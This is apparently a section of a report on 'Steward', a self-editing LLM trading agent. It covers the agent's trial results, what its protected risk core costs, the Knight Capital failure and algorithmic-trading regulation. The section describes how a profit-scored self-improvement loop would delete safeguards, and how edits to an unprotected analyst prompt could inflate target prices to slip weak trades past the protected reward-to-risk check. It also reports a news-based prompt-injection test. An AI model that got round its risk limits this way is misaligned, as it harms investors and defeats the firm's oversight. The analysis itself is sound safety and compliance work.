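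Steward traded from 8 April to 10 September 2026 with $100,000 of simulated money and real-time prices. It returned 5.0%, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, returned 12.4%. Neither proposed edit was in force during this period, since the gate had rejected one and the other came later, so the result doesn't show how Steward trades after editing its own prompts. Its memory did change daily, because code recorded how past trades had turned out and the Portfolio Manager read those records each morning.

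Steward had only 56% of its money invested on average, partly because 180 of its 492 orders expired or were cancelled. This explains some of the gap of 7.4 percentage points, so the gap does not measure how much return was lost to the protected core. Low investment does not explain the whole gap, however. A portfolio with 56% in SPY and the rest in Treasury bills would have returned 7.5%, and its maximum drawdown, or largest fall from a peak, would have been 2.5%, compared with a maximum drawdown of 6.0% for Steward.

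Feng and colleagues emphasise that Steward lost only 0.3% while a fund of semiconductor stocks fell 24.6%. The small loss was mostly due to the agents, which had sold their semiconductor stocks in May. In a simulation of the same period, the core's rules still allowed a 27% fall when an automatic strategy kept buying whatever had recently risen most. The circuit breaker never had to sell anything during the live trial.

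### What the core costs, and who would want to remove it

Feng and colleagues tested the core without a language model by running it on prices from 2015 to 2026. Each week, a simple program picked ten stocks, either at random or by momentum (those that had risen most over about six months).

| Picks | Protection | Yearly growth | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 17% | 37% | 0.81 |
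| Random | Full core | 14% | 28% | 0.82 |
| Momentum | None | 61% | 61% | 1.15 |
| Momentum | Core without circuit breaker | 50% | 60% | 1.09 |
| Momentum | Core without stops | 40% | 36% | 1.26 |
| Momentum | Full core | 41% | 33% | 1.30 |

The figures for random picks are medians of 50 runs, and the core reduced the maximum drawdown in every run. Some of this reduction came from the protected portfolio keeping at least 10% in cash, while the unprotected one invested all its money. The cash alone would turn a 37% fall into one of roughly 33%. The growth rates are too high because the program picked from a list of stocks drawn up in 2026, when everyone knew which companies had survived and done well, so only the differences between rows are informative.

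A self-improvement loop that scored versions by total profit would delete the core if it could edit it. Over 11 years, $100,000 grows to about $562,000 at 17% a year without the core, compared with about $423,000 at 14% with it. With momentum picks, deleting only the circuit breaker would raise growth from 41% to 50%, but it would also raise the maximum drawdown from 33% to 60%.

A loop that scored versions by their Sharpe ratio would keep the breaker, because the ratio falls from 1.30 to 1.09 without it. So a better score can protect this safeguard without a lock. But for random picks, the ratio is almost the same with and without the core, so a small change in the data could change the decision. Neither score would protect the example program's authenticity check.

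### Two proposals are not much pressure

Steward's trial produced two proposals, and neither tried to weaken a safeguard. Even if three-quarters of the Meta Reflector's proposals were harmful, two in a row would be harmless about one time in 16. MadEvolve tried 990 versions of a strategy in under 15 hours. Steward is limited to three proposals a quarter, so it would need more than 80 years to make that many.

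The selection pressure also differs. MadEvolve favours versions that earn more in a backtest, whereas Steward's gate doesn't check whether an edit raises profit, so it selects for short, novel text with a number in the justification. A loop that tried thousands of prompts and kept the most profitable would be much more likely to find gaps in the rules.

The argument that the core is protected therefore depends on its design. If the Meta Reflector can act only through the form, it can't rewrite the Risk Manager's prompt, however many proposals it makes. This argument is convincing for direct edits, but it doesn't cover changes to editable parts that supply input to the protected ones.

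Take the ratio of reward to risk, which Steward calculates for each trade as

(target price − entry price) / (entry price − stop price)

The Risk Manager's minimum ratio of potential gain to potential loss is 1.5. A stock with an entry price of $100, a stop at $95 and a target of $106 has a ratio of 1.2. Raising the target to $108 raises the ratio to 1.6. The protected core calculates the ratio, but the Technical Analyst suggests the target, and the Meta Reflector can edit the Technical Analyst's prompt. An edit that made the analyst slightly more optimistic would let weaker trades through without changing any protected code.

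The hard limits would still contain some of the damage, though less than they might seem to. The circuit breaker responds to each day's loss separately, and losing 3% a day for ten days would cost the account 26%.

Feng and colleagues attacked Steward in another way, by adding hostile instructions to its news. When they showed these directly to the Portfolio Manager, it followed none of them in 30 replays. This is encouraging evidence about outsiders who plant false news, but the replays didn't test what happens when the system's own search for profit works against the limits.

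### Knight Capital's missing server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost control of its order router after a software change. This is one of the best-documented failures of a change to trading software, though it did not involve AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published a detailed account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

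The router took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones to send to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a safeguard that counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete, but nobody was using it, so the fault caused no problems for seven years.

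In July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete at the same time. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the order router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When trading opened on 1 August, the setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and Power Peg kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

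Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

- A second technician could have noticed the missed server, but Knight had no written procedure that required this.
- An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails before the market opened, each with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- The router did not compare the orders it sent out with the ones it had received.
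- The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders.
- Staff had no procedure that told them when to disconnect a faulty system.

While looking for the cause, they also made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too. Easy reversal can therefore fail as a safeguard. Steward's engineers can undo a quarter's edits in one step, but that only helps if the earlier version is safe in the current system.

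People made all of these mistakes. No program rewrote itself, and no attacker set out to exploit the fault, although some other traders got better prices because of it. The case still shows how much one unchecked change can cost. Something similar to the 2005 change might happen in a self-modifying system. An edit could disable a safeguard that no test covers, and the damage might appear years later, after an unrelated edit.

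### What the trading rules require

The US Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight failed. The firm paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) sets more detailed technical standards for firms that use trading algorithms.

| | US Market Access Rule | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
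|---|---|---|
| Testing | No set test for new software, but controls must be reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders | Tests before deployment, in an environment separate from live trading, and yearly stress tests at twice the peak volume of the past six months |
| Changes | A general duty to control risk, which the SEC applied to installing new code | A person chosen by senior management reviews material changes and authorises substantial updates |
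| Limits | Controls that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds | Preset limits on orders, positions, and the number of instruments and trading venues |
| Shutdown | No specific off switch, though the SEC faulted Knight for not telling staff when to disconnect | The ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Regular review | At least once a year, with certification by the chief executive | A yearly self-assessment and validation report |

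Approval rules might not have saved Knight. Even if a manager had reviewed and approved the new code, the technician could still have missed a server. An off switch would have helped only if someone had used it quickly, because it cancels waiting orders but does not undo trades. Knight would have kept the positions it had already built up.

### Can a system that changes every day comply?

Both sets of rules allow frequent changes. The EU's approval requirements apply to the software that trades, not to every version a firm tries out. A loop could test thousands of versions overnight in a separate environment and submit one for approval each morning. That would mean about 250 approvals a year, or 500 hours of work if each review took two hours. A program that changed itself during the trading day would be much harder to fit into this process.

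The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) guidance for national regulators, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. It recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or change a risk control. Read literally, the definition would cover almost every useful self-edit, including daily changes that a firm might argue are too small to need a full review. It would also cover the sentence that Steward added for its Evening Analyst.

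ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The briefing is not binding and gives no threshold. One solution would be to measure the total change since the last fully tested version. If a program's typical order grew by 0.5% a day and the firm required a new test after a 10% change, the test would be due on day 20. Steward's replay method could make this comparison for a whole set of decisions.

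The briefing also covers "hard blocks", which automatically stop orders that exceed a limit. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's account of the guidance, firms should write these limits directly into the algorithm's code where possible. This makes a limit harder to bypass in ordinary software, but a system that can rewrite its own code can edit the limit too. A self-modifying system would need its hard blocks in a separate program, as in Steward.

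*ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, notes that a trading firm's compliance staff must understand in general terms how its algorithms work, which may be difficult with many AI tools. If an algorithm changes daily, they also have to keep that understanding up to date.

Some UK firms already appear to struggle with ordinary software. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined firms' compliance with the UK version of the same technical standard. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that the review found large differences between the ten firms it covered, and shortcomings in testing and deployment. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists out-of-date documents, inconsistent testing records and unclear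 responsibility for trading controls among the weaknesses.

A self-modifying system might keep better records than people do. The EU regulation requires firms to record when each material change took place, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Steward automatically logs every proposal and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. But when a language model writes an edit and a program approves it, the firm still has to decide which person to record as having made the change.
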